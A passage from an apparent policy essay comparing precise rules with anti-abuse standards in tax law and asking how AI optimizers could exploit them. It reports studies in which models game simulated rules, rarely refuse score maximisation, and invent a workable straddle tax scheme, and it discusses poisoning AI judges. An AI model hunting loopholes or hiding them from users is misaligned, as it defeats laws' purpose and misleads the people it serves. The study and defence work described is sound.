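A federal appeals court took a broader view in April 2026. Liberty Global, a telecommunications group, had exploited a gap between the starting dates of a deduction for foreign dividends and a new tax on foreign income, both part of the 2017 tax reform, according to Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit affirms district court economic substance doctrine*. In a series of steps it named Project Soy, the company generated $2.4 billion of foreign earnings and claimed the deduction. The court considered the steps as a whole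 and rejected the claim by two votes to one. It held that the economic substance doctrine is relevant at least when a taxpayer seeks a benefit Congress did not intend.

In August the full Tenth Circuit declined to rehear *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026). Judge Eid, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the majority's test gave courts and the government too much latitude. She would have looked at how earlier courts had used the doctrine.

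Her approach is more predictable, but it would give advisers a list of transactions that courts had left alone. The majority's approach keeps the standard open, but makes the threshold depend on the question the court must ultimately answer. Congress wrote the mismatched dates, but they don't show whether it would have accepted the result. Business groups backed Liberty Global's request for a rehearing, according to Crowell's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global* (2026). Companies still face different tests in different courts.

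### Britain, Canada, Europe and tax treaties

Other general anti-abuse standards use similar parts in different combinations.

| Standard | Purpose that triggers it | Further condition | Special penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US partnership regulation | Tax saving is a principal purpose | Result conflicts with the intent of partnership tax law | None |
| US economic substance test | No substantial purpose besides tax | Alternatively, no meaningful economic change | 20% or 40% of unpaid tax |
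| UK general anti-abuse rule | Tax advantage is a main purpose | Nobody could reasonably regard the conduct as reasonable | 60% of the tax advantage |
| Canadian rule since 2024 | Tax benefit is one of the main purposes | Misuse or abuse of the law | 25% of the tax benefit |
| EU anti-avoidance directive | Tax advantage is a main purpose | Arrangement is not genuine and defeats the law's purpose | Left to member states |
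| Treaty principal purpose test | Treaty benefit is a principal purpose | Benefit conflicts with the treaty's purpose | None |

The purpose test is easy to meet under most of these laws, since companies rarely reorganise without thinking about tax. The further condition therefore has to separate abuse from tax planning.

Britain's 2013 rule makes that condition hard for the tax authority to meet. A judge who thinks a scheme unreasonable must still uphold it if other people could reasonably disagree. Before using the rule, officials must also ask an independent advisory panel for its opinion, which a court must consider but need not follow. In its first opinion, in 2017, the panel found against a scheme that had rewarded employees with gold. The panel restrains officials who might overuse the standard. Honest taxpayers can learn from its published opinions what counts as abuse, though tax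 planners may also use them to adjust their schemes.

Canada strengthened its 1988 general anti-avoidance rule in 2024. The rule had covered only transactions carried out primarily for tax reasons, but it now covers those where tax is one of the main purposes. A significant lack of economic substance also tends to indicate abuse. Officials have three more years to reassess a transaction and can impose a new penalty, but a taxpayer can avoid both by disclosing the transaction.

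The EU directive, which member states have applied since 2019, requires them to disregard arrangements that lack valid commercial reasons reflecting economic reality. Judges still have to decide how far such tests reach. Law360's *EU Top Court Poised To Clarify Cross-Border Tax Rules* reports that the EU's highest court took up whether authorities can find abuse when a dividend goes to a genuine parent company rather than a shell.

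### Which layer should prevail

The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite gave a theoretical argument for this design in *Rules and Principles: A Theory of Legal Certainty* (2002). By "principles" he meant broad norms, which lawyers call standards. He accepted that rules are more certain for conduct that is simple, stable and of modest economic value. In complex, changing fields with large sums at stake, he thought principles were more certain, because advisers can play each new rule off against the existing ones. He expected most certainty from binding principles supported by non-binding rules, with the principle prevailing if the two conflict.

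Under such a system, Ann and Ben's seven-year waiting period would be guidance. Waiting seven years would usually satisfy the law, but would not protect a swap they had arranged on the first day.

Braithwaite's best evidence came from nursing homes. American inspectors applied hundreds of specific rules, while Australian inspectors applied 31 broad standards, such as whether a home was "homelike". The Australians agreed with one another more reliably. The Americans had too many rules to check, and different inspectors concentrated on different ones. Precise rules can therefore produce unpredictable decisions, but it is easier for two people to agree about a building they have both visited than about a scheme designed to look like ordinary business.

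Braithwaite also thought that regulators and businesses must keep talking until they share an understanding of the principle. In tax, some of those conversations are between advisers and clients who want permission. Raskolnikov's worry that advice becomes more permissive with each approval applies here too.

In *Equity as Meta-Law* (2021), the American property scholar Henry Smith gives the second layer a narrower role. He argues that courts of equity worked best when they had limited powers over the ordinary rules. They used those powers against opportunism, among other things, which Smith defines as undesirable conduct that lawmakers can't define, detect and deter at reasonable cost with rules written in advance.

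Suppose a builder accidentally puts a wall six inches over a boundary. The strip is worth $500, and moving the wall would cost $200,000. Under the ordinary rule, the neighbour can insist on removal, so he can demand almost $200,000 to leave the wall alone. A court applying equity may refuse to order removal and award the neighbour damages instead. It wouldn't normally protect a builder who had crossed the boundary on purpose.

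In Smith's account, the court departs from the rule only after it sees a warning sign, such as bad faith or hardship far out of proportion to the wrong, so most landowners can rely on the boundary. Either side can ask the court for help, which avoids the objection that critics make to the partnership regulation. But the warning signs are hard to keep narrow. American courts began by refusing to protect land buyers who knew of an earlier sale, and later also considered what a buyer should have inferred from evidence such as manure on the land.

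### Safe harbours and disclosure

A safe harbour can protect honest people from an uncertain standard. The Treasury considered one for small partnerships, but said in the Federal Register (1994) that it might be inappropriate given the regulation's purpose. Commentators suggested basing it on the number of partners, the value of the assets or the size of the tax saving. Any of these would have given planners a threshold to stay under. If the law exempted partnerships that saved less than $1 million in tax, an adviser could divide a $10 million scheme among 11 partnerships.

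A safe harbour is less risky if it describes conduct that would do no harm even if everyone copied it. The Treasury used worked examples instead of safe harbours, and warned that changing any fact might change the result. The examples give ordinary businesses some guidance, but less protection than a safe harbour would.

An anti-abuse standard also does little against schemes the authorities never see, so some countries make people report them. *Indicator deep dive*, an analysis for the Tax Justice Network (Michel and colleagues, 2026), traces these laws to the United States, which began requiring reports from promoters of tax shelters in 1984 and from taxpayers in 2000. Many disclosure laws use "hallmarks", features that suggest a scheme may be abusive, such as an adviser swearing the client to secrecy or charging a share of the tax saved. Officials can therefore learn about a scheme without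 having anticipated how it works.

In 2015 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, recommended disclosure only as a "best practice", and few countries acted on the recommendation until the EU adopted its own regime. Data published by the Tax Justice Network in November 2026 show that mandatory reporting has declined, while AI is creating new challenges for tax transparency. Hallmarks based on fees or secrecy are designed for schemes that somebody sells, so a company that designed a scheme with its own software might not trigger them.

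Disclosure laws can fail in other ways. The accounting researcher Erin Towery (2017) studied large American companies after the IRS made them report uncertain tax positions for which they had set money aside in their accounts. The companies set aside less but claimed no fewer tax benefits. Some apparently changed their accounts to avoid reporting. Officials can also lose in court if they go beyond asking for information. According to Mealey's *Texas Federal Judge Upholds IRS Disclosure Rule, Vacates Listed Transactions* (2026), a Texas judge in April 2026 upheld the IRS's power to require disclosure of some micro-captive arrangements, but struck down its classification of others as abusive because the IRS hadn't made the necessary finding.

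### A parallel in digital markets

The EU's Digital Markets Act uses the same design for large technology platforms. It presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper", with special duties towards users and competitors, if it passes certain thresholds, including 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 13 forbids companies to split up their services to stay below the thresholds, much as American law forbids people to split cash deposits.

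Article 13 also forbids gatekeepers to undermine their duties by contractual, commercial or technical means, including interface design. For example, a gatekeeper that must let users choose another app store could comply literally while hiding the option behind many menus and a frightening warning. Article 13 prohibits this because of its effect, so the European Commission would not have to prove why the company designed the screens that way. Only a few companies are gatekeepers, and they deal with the Commission regularly, so the conditions are close to those Braithwaite had in mind.

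### Rare use, narrow readings and slow cases

A standard that officials rarely use may not deter anyone. IRS examiners had to consult specialists and the national office before applying the partnership regulation. For years after 2010, they also needed an executive's approval to raise the codified economic substance doctrine, a requirement the agency ended in 2022. Crowell's *Documenting Business Purpose After IRS 10th Circ. Win* reports that examiners have begun raising the doctrine more often, without clear guidance on when it is relevant.

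Judges can also weaken a standard by reading it narrowly. Australia's highest court held that the country's old anti-avoidance provision, though very broadly worded, did not apply to people who used a choice the tax law offered them. In *Cridland* (1977), the court let a university student average his income over several years, a benefit meant for farmers, after he bought into a trust that ran a farming business. Parliament replaced the provision in 1981.

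American appeals courts similarly let Compaq and IES keep the benefit of their foreign-dividend trades in 2001. The courts measured profit before foreign tax, so they counted the amount the foreign government had withheld as part of each company's earnings. Calculated this way, the trades were profitable and met the doctrine's requirement of economic substance.

The Pimlico case shows how slow the process can be. In 2002 an American investor paid about $300,000 for a stake in a partnership arrangement that held unpaid Brazilian invoices. Through it he claimed most of a $22.7 million loss that a Brazilian company had suffered. The IRS disallowed the loss in 2011, and the Tax Court held a trial in 2015 but did not rule until 2024. It found that the Brazilian company had really sold the invoices, and that the arrangement also failed the partnership regulation. In 2025 an appeals court agreed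 about the sale, relying on the presumption for payments within two years, but did not decide whether the regulation was valid. Bloomberg Tax's *Supreme Court Passes on $22.7 Million Distressed Debt Sale Case* (2026) reports that in March the Supreme Court refused to hear the case.

Congress closed the loophole for later transactions in 2004, two decades before the Tax Court applied the standard. That change did not cover the 2002 deduction. The standard could, but on appeal a precise presumption was enough to decide the case. Pimlico's lawyers, Temkin and colleagues (2026), told the Supreme Court that no court had ever upheld the partnership regulation when its validity was challenged. They argued that the tax authority may not override the words of a statute, especially since the Court ruled in 2024 that judges need not defer to agencies' readings of the law. They were arguing for a client,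 but a standard whose validity is still in doubt after 30 years is a weak deterrent.

Rare use could also mean that a standard works, because people avoid schemes it would cover. No study seems to have measured how much avoidance the partnership regulation, the British rule or Canada's 2024 reform has prevented. Official estimates of the tax Britain loses to avoidance have fallen since 2013, but in 2014 Parliament also began requiring users of many schemes to pay the disputed tax before their cases were over. That removed the advantage of delay and may have deterred more people than the anti-abuse rule did.

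## What AI systems do when they search precise rules for loopholes

Lawmakers wrote anti-abuse standards to deal with schemes designed by human advisers, whose work is slow and expensive. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) reports that many American tax lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour. For that study, a specialist needed at least nine hours to reconstruct and check each known scheme, even with public sources that outlined it. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can write a possible scheme in minutes at little cost.

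### A simple model of search

The following model is only an illustration, since nobody has measured its main quantity for a real law. Suppose that a fraction f of the plans someone might try would satisfy a rule while defeating its purpose. If that person tries N plans independently, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − f)^N

If one plan in a thousand works, f is 0.001. A planner who tries 100 plans has about a 10 per cent chance of finding a loophole. With 1,000 tries the chance is 63 per cent, and with 10,000 the planner is almost sure to find one. At nine hours a plan and $1,000 an hour, 1,000 tries would cost $9 million in legal fees, so few clients would pay for them.

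A patch lowers f. If lawmakers close half the loopholes, the chance that the planner with 100 tries finds one falls from 10 per cent to 5, but the planner with 10,000 tries still has a chance of more than 99 per cent.

The formula assumes that the tries are independent and that the planner can recognise a plan that works. A language model given the same question 1,000 times will often repeat itself, so later tries add less. A model that learns from its earlier tries may do better than the formula predicts.

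### Real rules with their amendments removed

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested a model that learns in this way. Their benchmark, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated settings. Thirty-two are based on real rules, such as those on insider trading, drug patents and airline tickets, that authorities amended to close loopholes people had found. The researchers removed the amendments and checked whether the model would find the same loopholes. Another 20 settings contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 move those loopholes to invented worlds, such as a magical academy, where knowledge of real institutions helps little.

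In each round, the model reads the rule, the patches so far and a list of what earns or loses points. In the social media setting, for example, it gains a point for every 1,000 views and loses 100 for a suspended account. The instructions are to get a high score, and they do not mention loopholes. The model writes six plans in ordinary prose, and a second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, works out what actions each plan involves, what would happen and how many points it would earn.

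Whenever a plan exploits a loophole, the system adds a patch against that loophole. A plan that breaks a patch gets no reward. Any other plan gets a reward based on its rank within the round, plus a larger bonus if it beats the best score so far. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to write more plans like the successful ones. Ten rounds produce 60 plans.

Liu and colleagues compared this with three ways of getting 60 plans from the same model without training it. Recall is the share of real amendments whose loophole the method found, and precision is the share of its strategies that matched a real amendment.

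| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Training, with a patch after each exploit | 61.25% | 90.85% |
| Independent tries | 53.75% | 84.34% |
| Repeated prompting with the growing list of patches | 42.81% | 79.32% |
| Combining and altering the best earlier plans | 53.44% | 78.73% |

Training helped, but the untrained model found more than half the loopholes in 60 independent tries. Most of the danger therefore doesn't depend on anyone training a model against a particular law.

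The 32 real loopholes were public knowledge, so the model may have read about some of them. The trained model still found 52 per cent of the loopholes in the invented worlds, which partly answers this objection. But training gave no advantage there, since independent tries found 61 per cent. Liu and colleagues think this is because each invented world is built around a planted loophole, which leaves little to learn once the model has found it. Real rules, by contrast, have several weaknesses that interact.

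### Two of the simulated rules

American law delays approval of a generic drug for 30 months if the maker of the original sues over a patent. Drug companies used to obtain several of these delays in a row, until Congress limited them to one per application in 2003. In the simulation, the first patch closed this loophole. The next patches restricted payments to rivals for staying off the market, which the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later patches dealt with tactics that bills in Congress would restrict but that it has not yet banned, such as moving patients to a slightly altered product. Liu and colleagues call this match with history a tendency that may not hold in other settings.

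The results in the airline setting are less impressive. One plan matched nine of the ten real amendments. It recommends "hidden-city" tickets, where a passenger going to Chicago buys a cheaper ticket to Denver that changes planes in Chicago, then skips the second flight. It also advises taking only hand luggage, since a checked bag would go on to Denver, and keeping frequent flyer accounts separate from such bookings to escape detection, which is closer to evasion than to gaming. Some of its advice is ordinary, such as booking 7 to 16 weeks ahead. A plan that mentions this many tricks can match many amendments without working out any of them in detail. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their AI judge may give broad strategies too much credit.

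### Penalties, patches and self-criticism

The researchers also multiplied every penalty by up to 20, so that a suspended social media account lost the model as many as 2,000 points instead of 100. The model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of the historical ones, probably because a penalty for breaking a rule doesn't affect someone who has found a way to comply with it. The American penalty for transactions without economic substance, by contrast, applies even to schemes that satisfy the wording of the tax code.

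Changes to the training method also had little effect. In three of the settings, the most effective change, which made the model's plans less varied, reduced recall from 70 to 57 per cent.

Liu and colleagues then ran five of the historical settings for 100 rounds instead of ten. The model found 219 distinct loopholes, including 65 in the airline rules and 12 in a basketball league's salary cap, and the system added 198 patches. New loopholes appeared throughout, though some later plans reused earlier tricks, reworded to fit the patches better.

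But the patches had some effect. In most settings the highest score came early and later plans earned less. In four of the five settings, no plan passed the checks in the final round. An AI model also wrote the patches, and many of them banned a visible symptom but left the underlying method available. A skilled drafter might have closed more loopholes with each amendment, though Congress has often had to revise its own fixes to tax law.

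When the researchers asked the model to review its own strategies, it flagged only 37 per cent of the loopholes as exploitative. It tended to miss those that depended on unclear procedures or on how institutions interact. Models often refused a direct request to hack a system and find a loophole, but they almost never refused to maximise a score under the same rules. A company that asks a model for the lowest lawful tax bill may therefore be given a loophole it didn't ask for, without being told that it is one.

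### How far the simulations can be trusted

Liu and colleagues present the results as evidence of a mechanism, not a measure of real damage. Apart from the simulated patches, the experiment includes no response to the plans from courts, agencies or competitors. The AI judge that matched strategies to amendments agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 pairs, but two human annotators working separately agreed with each other on only 83. The main model was a small one from Alibaba's Qwen family, with weights that anyone can download. Four other small open models found between 46 and 52 per cent of the historical loopholes.

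The simulator also returns a score immediately. A planner can get similarly quick feedback from a percentage test, but the investor in the Pimlico case waited more than 20 years to learn whether his deduction was lawful. A model that learns by trial and error would get much less feedback in such a case, unless it could predict what the court would decide.

### Inventing tax schemes

Blair-Stanek and colleagues tested models on real tax law instead of a simulation. Their dataset, Shelter Check, contains 36 known American tax schemes, 29 of them from the IRS's official list of transactions to watch for. They gave two models the relevant legal texts, a taxpayer's circumstances and a goal, and asked for a complete scheme. A tax expert graded the answers from 0 to 3 and gave full marks to any scheme that worked, even if it differed from the known one. OpenAI's o1-preview earned full marks on 11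 problems and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 on 7.

One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. It uses a common trust fund, which pools several people's investments, and a straddle, a pair of bets in which one side gains whatever the other loses. Suppose a taxpayer owns 90 per cent of the fund, and the fund's straddle has a $1 million loss on one side and a $1 million gain on the other. The fund sells the losing side, which gives the taxpayer a $900,000 loss to set against other income. The other participants then put in enough money to reduce the taxpayer's share to 10 per cent. Later in the same year, the fund sells the winning side, and the taxpayer reports only $100,000 of the gain. The taxpayer has an $800,000 net loss on paper, although the two bets cancelled out.

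Congress had restricted straddles that take the loss in one year and the gain in a later one. This scheme avoids the restriction by closing both sides in the same year. Blair-Stanek and colleagues searched court decisions and IRS documents and found no earlier version. Full marks meant only that the scheme worked under the legal texts in the prompt and was commercially realistic, so a court might still reject it for lack of economic substance.

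The prompts also made the search much easier because each one included provisions that people had already used in a scheme, picked from hundreds of thousands of pages of American tax law. In the search model, f was far higher than it would be for a planner who started with the whole tax code.

### Recognising a scheme that works

The models were worse at judging schemes than their best inventions suggest. Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each known scheme so that the scheme would certainly fail, then asked newer models whether it was "viable", meaning that someone could reasonably defend it. Defensibility matters because an American taxpayer who discloses a position with a reasonable basis may avoid a penalty even if the position turns out to be wrong. OpenAI's o3 called 12 of the 36 broken schemes viable, Google's Gemini 2.5 called 14 viable, and Claude 4 called 20 viable.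 The researchers had rewritten the broken steps until none of the three models called any of the schemes *correct*.

A planner who relied on such a checker would still need a lot of expert time. If one plan in 1,000 works and the checker passes a third of the others, as o3 did, an expert will have to read about 333 bad plans to find one good one. (The broken schemes closely resembled real ones, so a checker might reject ordinary bad plans more easily.)

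Models of that period were also poor at exploiting simple ambiguities. Suppose a tax relief is open to people who are "over 65 and disabled or veterans". A 30-year-old veteran qualifies if "over 65" applies only to disabled people, but not if it applies to both groups. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) tested models on such wording in games and tax problems. In the games, Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the ambiguity more than the other models did, but still far less than it could have. The tax results are harder to interpret because the models often assumed that the government wanted people to pay less.

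Formal planning software can do some of the checking. In *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* (2025), Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles built a prototype in which a language model translates legal provisions into precise logical conditions. A separate program then tries many ways to structure a company's subsidiaries and patent licences, and calculates the tax under each arrangement.

Their imaginary company earns $700 million in the United States, $300 million in Germany, and smaller sums in the Netherlands and Ireland. It does the same business under every arrangement, so its profit after tax should hardly vary. When the researchers ranked the arrangements by profit, it rose in steep steps, which suggested loopholes. The most profitable arrangements relied on two Dutch provisions far more often than the others did. Another program then identified the structure that the profitable arrangements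 shared, in which an Irish company managed from Bermuda licensed patents to a Dutch company, which licensed them to the rest of the corporate group. This is the core of the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", which multinationals used to avoid billions of dollars in tax from about 2000 to 2020.

The researchers chose the countries and provisions with this scheme in mind, so the result is less of a discovery than it sounds. But the program calculates the tax itself, so the method doesn't require a language model to judge whether a scheme works. The calculation depends on how accurately the law is translated, and Fratrič and colleagues found that even the larger models they tried did not translate it reliably enough.

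### Evidence from late 2026

The scores above probably understate what current systems would find. OpenAI released o1-preview in 2024, and much stronger models are now widely available, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of Shelter Check or SocioHack with the models of late 2026.

In the most recent evidence, quoted in Schneier's *AIs Hacking the Law* (2026), researchers used language models to find a "substantial number" of vulnerabilities in German law. As far as they know, nobody had recorded these before. They published only examples that they thought would do no serious harm. The passage Schneier quotes gives no error rate for the models, and if the gaps are new, no court has yet decided whether they work. The researchers say that courts handle most exploits through interpretation. But they worry that courts could cope partly because people seldom found such gaps, and that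 cheap legal reasoning will make finding them common.

Courts may also act too late. *Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents* (Diakopoulos, 2026) describes work by Sadler and Sherburn on legal zero-days, which are newly discovered flaws in the law that would cause serious harm before any court could rule and would take a long time to fix. The term comes from computer security, where a "zero-day" is a flaw that attackers can use before the developer has had time to repair it. Few tax loopholes would count as legal zero-days, since a government can usually recover unpaid tax later if it wins in court.

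Together, the studies give good evidence that a model searching precise rules will find loopholes, and that specific patches slow it down but don't stop it. They provide no evidence that open standards would do better, because none of them tested the same model under a standard. A direct test could take SocioHack's airline rules, replace the patches with one sentence forbidding plans that defeat the rules' purpose, and have an adjudicator apply that sentence to each plan.

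### Testing a law before enacting it

Lawmakers can run the same searches before planners do. Shapiro (2026), in *Posting Through the Singularity*, compares this to how Microsoft dealt with faulty device drivers, the programs that connect Windows to hardware such as printers. Faulty drivers used to crash many computers, so Microsoft began using a model checker, a tool based on mathematical logic, to catch the faults before the drivers shipped. A legislature could similarly give a draft tax law to several AI models, ask each for a plan that minimizes the tax owed, and have its lawyers examine the plans that look wrong. Liu and colleagues also propose testing rules before they take effect, but they stress that experts would have to check the models' output.

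Suppose a draft has ten loopholes that are equally easy to find, and one plan in 1,000 exploits one of them. If a test finds six, roughly the trained model's rate in SocioHack, and the drafters close them without opening others, f falls from 0.001 to 0.0004. A planner with 1,000 tries then has a 33 per cent chance of success instead of 63 per cent, but 2,500 tries would bring it back to 63 per cent. The legislature has to find every loophole to be safe, because a planner needs only one. A law may also stay in force for decades while models improve, so a single test before enactment isn't enough.

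Even so, testing a law early has advantages over patching it later. If drafters find a gap before the law takes effect, the government loses no revenue through it, and nobody has arranged a business around it or will lobby to keep it. Lawmakers usually patch a loophole after planners have used it, as Congress did with foreign dividends. The tests could also show lawmakers that a precise draft needs an anti-abuse standard behind it, if the models keep finding plans that work after each round of fixes.

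Drafters could still do harm by trying to close every loophole the models find. Each fix adds wording that can interact with other rules or restrict honest conduct. Fratrič and colleagues advise restricting only the most serious schemes and tolerating some minor avoidance, partly because any search depends on one reading of the law. They also leave the choice of amendment to human policymakers.

One proposal is for public or private bodies to evaluate every new law openly and keep the results in a public database. Publication lets outsiders check the work and makes it harder for a legislature to ignore a gap that benefits its friends. But for a law already in force, the database would also give anyone a list of schemes to use. Blair-Stanek and colleagues were more cautious. They gave all 36 of their schemes to IRS researchers but published only five, and they offer the rest only to researchers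 who want to help fight tax abuse.

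## Whether open standards would hold against a superhuman optimizer

An optimizer is an agent that searches many possible actions for the one that scores best on its objective, and a superhuman one could search far faster than any team of lawyers. Under a precise rule, it could check each plan against an exact boundary, such as a seven-year deadline. An anti-abuse standard such as the American partnership regulation has no exact boundary, because it covers plans whose results conflict with the intent of the law. This is the main argument for using standards against an optimizer.

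A test of purpose also lets a court treat the optimizer's search as evidence of abuse. If Ann and Ben had a model draft 10,000 partnership agreements and signed the one with the lowest tax bill, the court could infer that saving tax was a principal purpose of the partnership. Under the seven-year rule, how they found the agreement wouldn't matter.

An adjudicator has to apply an open standard, so an optimizer can search for a plan that the adjudicator will accept, whether or not the plan respects the law's purpose.

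### Searching for a plan that an adjudicator will accept

In the search model for rules, a plan either worked or failed. Under a standard, each plan has some chance of acceptance, p. Suppose a plan gains its owner 1 if the adjudicator accepts it and costs 4 in penalties if not. The average result is

p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

so the plan pays only if p is above 0.8. If plans' chances of acceptance range evenly from 0 to 1, a planner with one plan will find it worth trying 20 per cent of the time. A planner with ten independent plans will have at least one worth trying 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent, of the time. The numbers are invented, but they show how a penalty that stops most people with a single scheme may stop very few who can choose among many.

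The table shows how the result changes if adjudicators reject any plan they discover came from a search, or if the penalty is smaller.

| | Chance of acceptance needed if the search stays hidden | At least one of 10 plans pays | At least one of 100 plans pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 4, searches never discovered | Above 0.8 | 89% | Over 99.9% |
| Penalty of 4, one search in ten discovered | Above 0.89 | 69% | Over 99.9% |
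| Penalty of 4, one search in five discovered | No chance is high enough | 0% | 0% |
| Penalty of 1, searches never discovered | Above 0.5 | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| No penalty | Above 0 | 100% | 100% |

Discovering one search in five makes searching pointless, because even a plan otherwise certain to succeed has only a 0.8 chance. This is encouraging for standards, but it depends on courts being able to tell abusive searches from careful planning. A company with a real joint venture may also ask a model to compare 20 structures, and a court that held this against it would punish it for taking care. The honest company will also probably keep its records, while the abusive one can delete them and have a model write a plausible business purpose for the plan it chose. A very capable optimizer might leave no list of rejected drafts.

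Penalties may also fail to reach whoever chose the plan. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) says that an AI agent designed only to do what its user intends would lack many of the reasons people have to obey the law, such as fear of prison or a damaged reputation. A court can make the agent's owner pay instead, which works if the owner has money and controls what the agent does. But many owners will have insurance, and liability then improves their behaviour only if insurers can price the risk accurately or help reduce it. The report notes that insurers seem to have done little to improve companies' cybersecurity. Government agencies are even harder to deter, because they have various immunities and pay damages with public money.

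### When the optimizer can predict the judge

The analysis so far assumes that the planner knows each plan's chance of acceptance, but few planners do. Suppose a planner's estimates are right half the time and uninformative otherwise. On average, a plan it rates at 0.9 then has a real chance of about 0.7, and trying it loses 0.5. Searching through more plans can make the problem worse, because the highest-rated plan is often one the planner has overrated. Vagueness therefore gives real protection as long as planners predict judges badly.

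Better predictions would remove that protection. For an optimizer that could predict nearly every decision, the standard would become a rule in Kaplow's sense, while a shopkeeper without such a system would still have to guess. This would reverse the advantage Raban saw in standards, that honest people might understand them better than planners do.

Once judges see what planners are doing, they could change how they read the standard. Unlike a fix to a tax rule, a new reading can apply to plans people have already carried out. But judges can do this only in cases that reach the court, and there could be more of those than courts can handle when legal reasoning takes little effort.

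### Too many plausible cases

Standards work best for unusual conduct, which a court can consider one case at a time. If thousands of people can each produce a new scheme with a respectable argument, the court has to examine every argument, and the schemes continue in the meantime. Suppose the court in the model can hear only one case in five and the rest succeed by default. The average result rises from 5p − 4 to p, so any plan with some chance of acceptance is worth trying. To restore the original threshold of 0.8, the penalty would have to rise from 4 to 24.

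Governments have several advantages in this contest. They decide what counts as winning a case, so they could send disputes over a few dangerous activities to a specialist tribunal with its own procedures. They could also require a licence, so that a company would have to persuade an official before acting and couldn't rely on a gap in the law. They can spend months testing a draft law in private, and if they restrict access to the strongest models, they can test it with better models than the public has. AI could also help them apply a standard consistently across many cases.

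Planners have advantages too. Companies can usually adopt new tools faster than courts and legislatures, whose procedures are slow partly by design. Companies can also study a published law while keeping their own plans secret, and the profits from one successful scheme can pay for lawyers and lobbying to defend it.

Governments seem best placed to require approval in advance where a law covers a few companies and the stakes are high, as with the largest AI developers. This is harder in tax, because no authority could examine every partnership before it starts. Applicants can study a licensing official and try to persuade them, as litigants can with a judge. But refusing a licence prevents the harm, whereas a court usually acts after it has happened.

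### Directives for each case

*The Death of Rules and Standards* (Casey and Niblett, 2015) proposes a form of law that would avoid the choice between rules and standards. Lawmakers would set a goal, and machines would turn it into "a vast catalog of simple commands for all possible scenarios", called micro-directives. Under Montana's old speed law, for example, a dashboard might have shown Rudy Stanko that he could drive at 78 miles per hour on that stretch of road that morning. He would have known exactly what the law required, and the limit would have suited the conditions better than a single statewide limit.

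Such directives could reduce the gaps that come from crude categories. But a directive is a rule for the person who receives it, and a planner can change the facts to see whether the directive changes. Suppose Ann and Ben submit a draft agreement and a machine tells them they will owe tax. They lengthen the partnership by a year, then add a small office, then bring in a third partner, and stop when the result is that they will owe nothing. They get the same kind of immediate feedback that helped the model in SocioHack find loopholes in simulated rules.

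The tax authority could charge for each query and refuse to answer questions about hypothetical plans. This would slow the search but also deny honest people some of the guidance that makes directives attractive. Lawmakers would still have to state the goal precisely enough for a machine to pursue it. If they told the system to minimise crashes and forgot about delays, every directive would repeat the mistake.

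### AI judges

Courts could also use AI to decide cases faster. The American Arbitration Association has already developed an AI-driven platform for private disputes, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on an April 2026 lecture by the legal scholar Eric Posner.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had tested on 31 American federal judges. The researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision fitted precedent. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent but not to sympathy, which had some influence on the human judges. In another experiment, human judges and an AI had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a case. The judges were inconsistent and made some mistakes, while the AI applied the law consistently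 and without error, whether the governing law was a rule or a standard.

An adjudicator like this would be hard to sway with sympathetic facts, but Posner calls it a formalist, and a planner with a technically perfect scheme hopes for a formalist judge. Earl had to look beyond the literal words of a valid will and a clear statute to stop Elmer Palmer from inheriting. The experiments don't show how an AI judge would treat the planner's scheme under an anti-abuse standard, because following that standard means looking beyond the literal result. A formalist might do this reliably if the law clearly required it.

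Consistency has a similar drawback. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), every model tested gave criminal sentences closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. This would treat defendants more equally, if the average is roughly right. It would also make decisions easier to predict, which helps an optimizer more than anyone else.

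*LLMs in Court* reports that small changes in wording, and the choice of model, can alter the legal conclusions an AI reaches. Human judges also respond to how lawyers frame a case, but nobody can argue the same case before a human judge 10,000 times and keep only the best version. If a court uses a model that anyone can run, a planner can do that privately before filing. *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* questions the common assumption that replacing a judge with an AI that reaches the same decisions would leave the legal system much the same. Private rehearsal is a good reason to doubt that assumption, because it would change what planners bring to court even if the AI decided every case as the judge would have.

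A planner might also influence the model before any case begins. Panelists in a discussion reported in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* worried that outsiders can plant false material where developers collect training data. Such influence would be harder to detect if, as Posner worries, the reasons a model gives are not what produced its decision. An appeals court could then read a persuasive opinion without finding the mistake.

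A court could keep its model private, change it often, and have people review some of its decisions. It could also require several models to agree. A plan that needed approval from five independent judges would need about a 0.96 chance with each to have a 0.8 chance overall. Only 36 per cent of planners with ten plans would then have one worth trying, compared with 89 per cent when there is one judge. With 100 plans, though, about 99 per cent would have one. The judges also wouldn't be independent if they came from the same few developers and shared the same blind spots. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, warns that AI could make legal doctrine more centralised and brittle. He also expects AI agents to help write and interpret the law, in which case an optimizer might influence the standard as well as the judge.

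### Agents that follow the law

Since penalties may not reach an AI agent and courts may act too late, some researchers want developers to build obedience to the law into the agent. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents in high-stakes settings such as government should serve their users only within the law. They would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. Earlier scholars usually imagined translating a few legal rules into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary because current models can reason about ordinary legal language, including open-ended standards.

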